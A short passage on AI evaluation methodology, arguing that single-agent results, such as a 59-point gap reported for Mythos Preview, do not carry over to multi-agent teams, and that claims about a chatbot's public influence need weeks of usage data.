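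A good result for a single agent doesn't support a claim about a team of agents running the same model, as the 59-point gap for Mythos Preview shows. A developer who plans to use a team has to test that team with its actual division of work and authority, because appointing a safety lead can change the result even if the model stays the same. To support a claim about a chatbot's influence on the public, researchers need data on how people use it over weeks, including how often the subject comes up.
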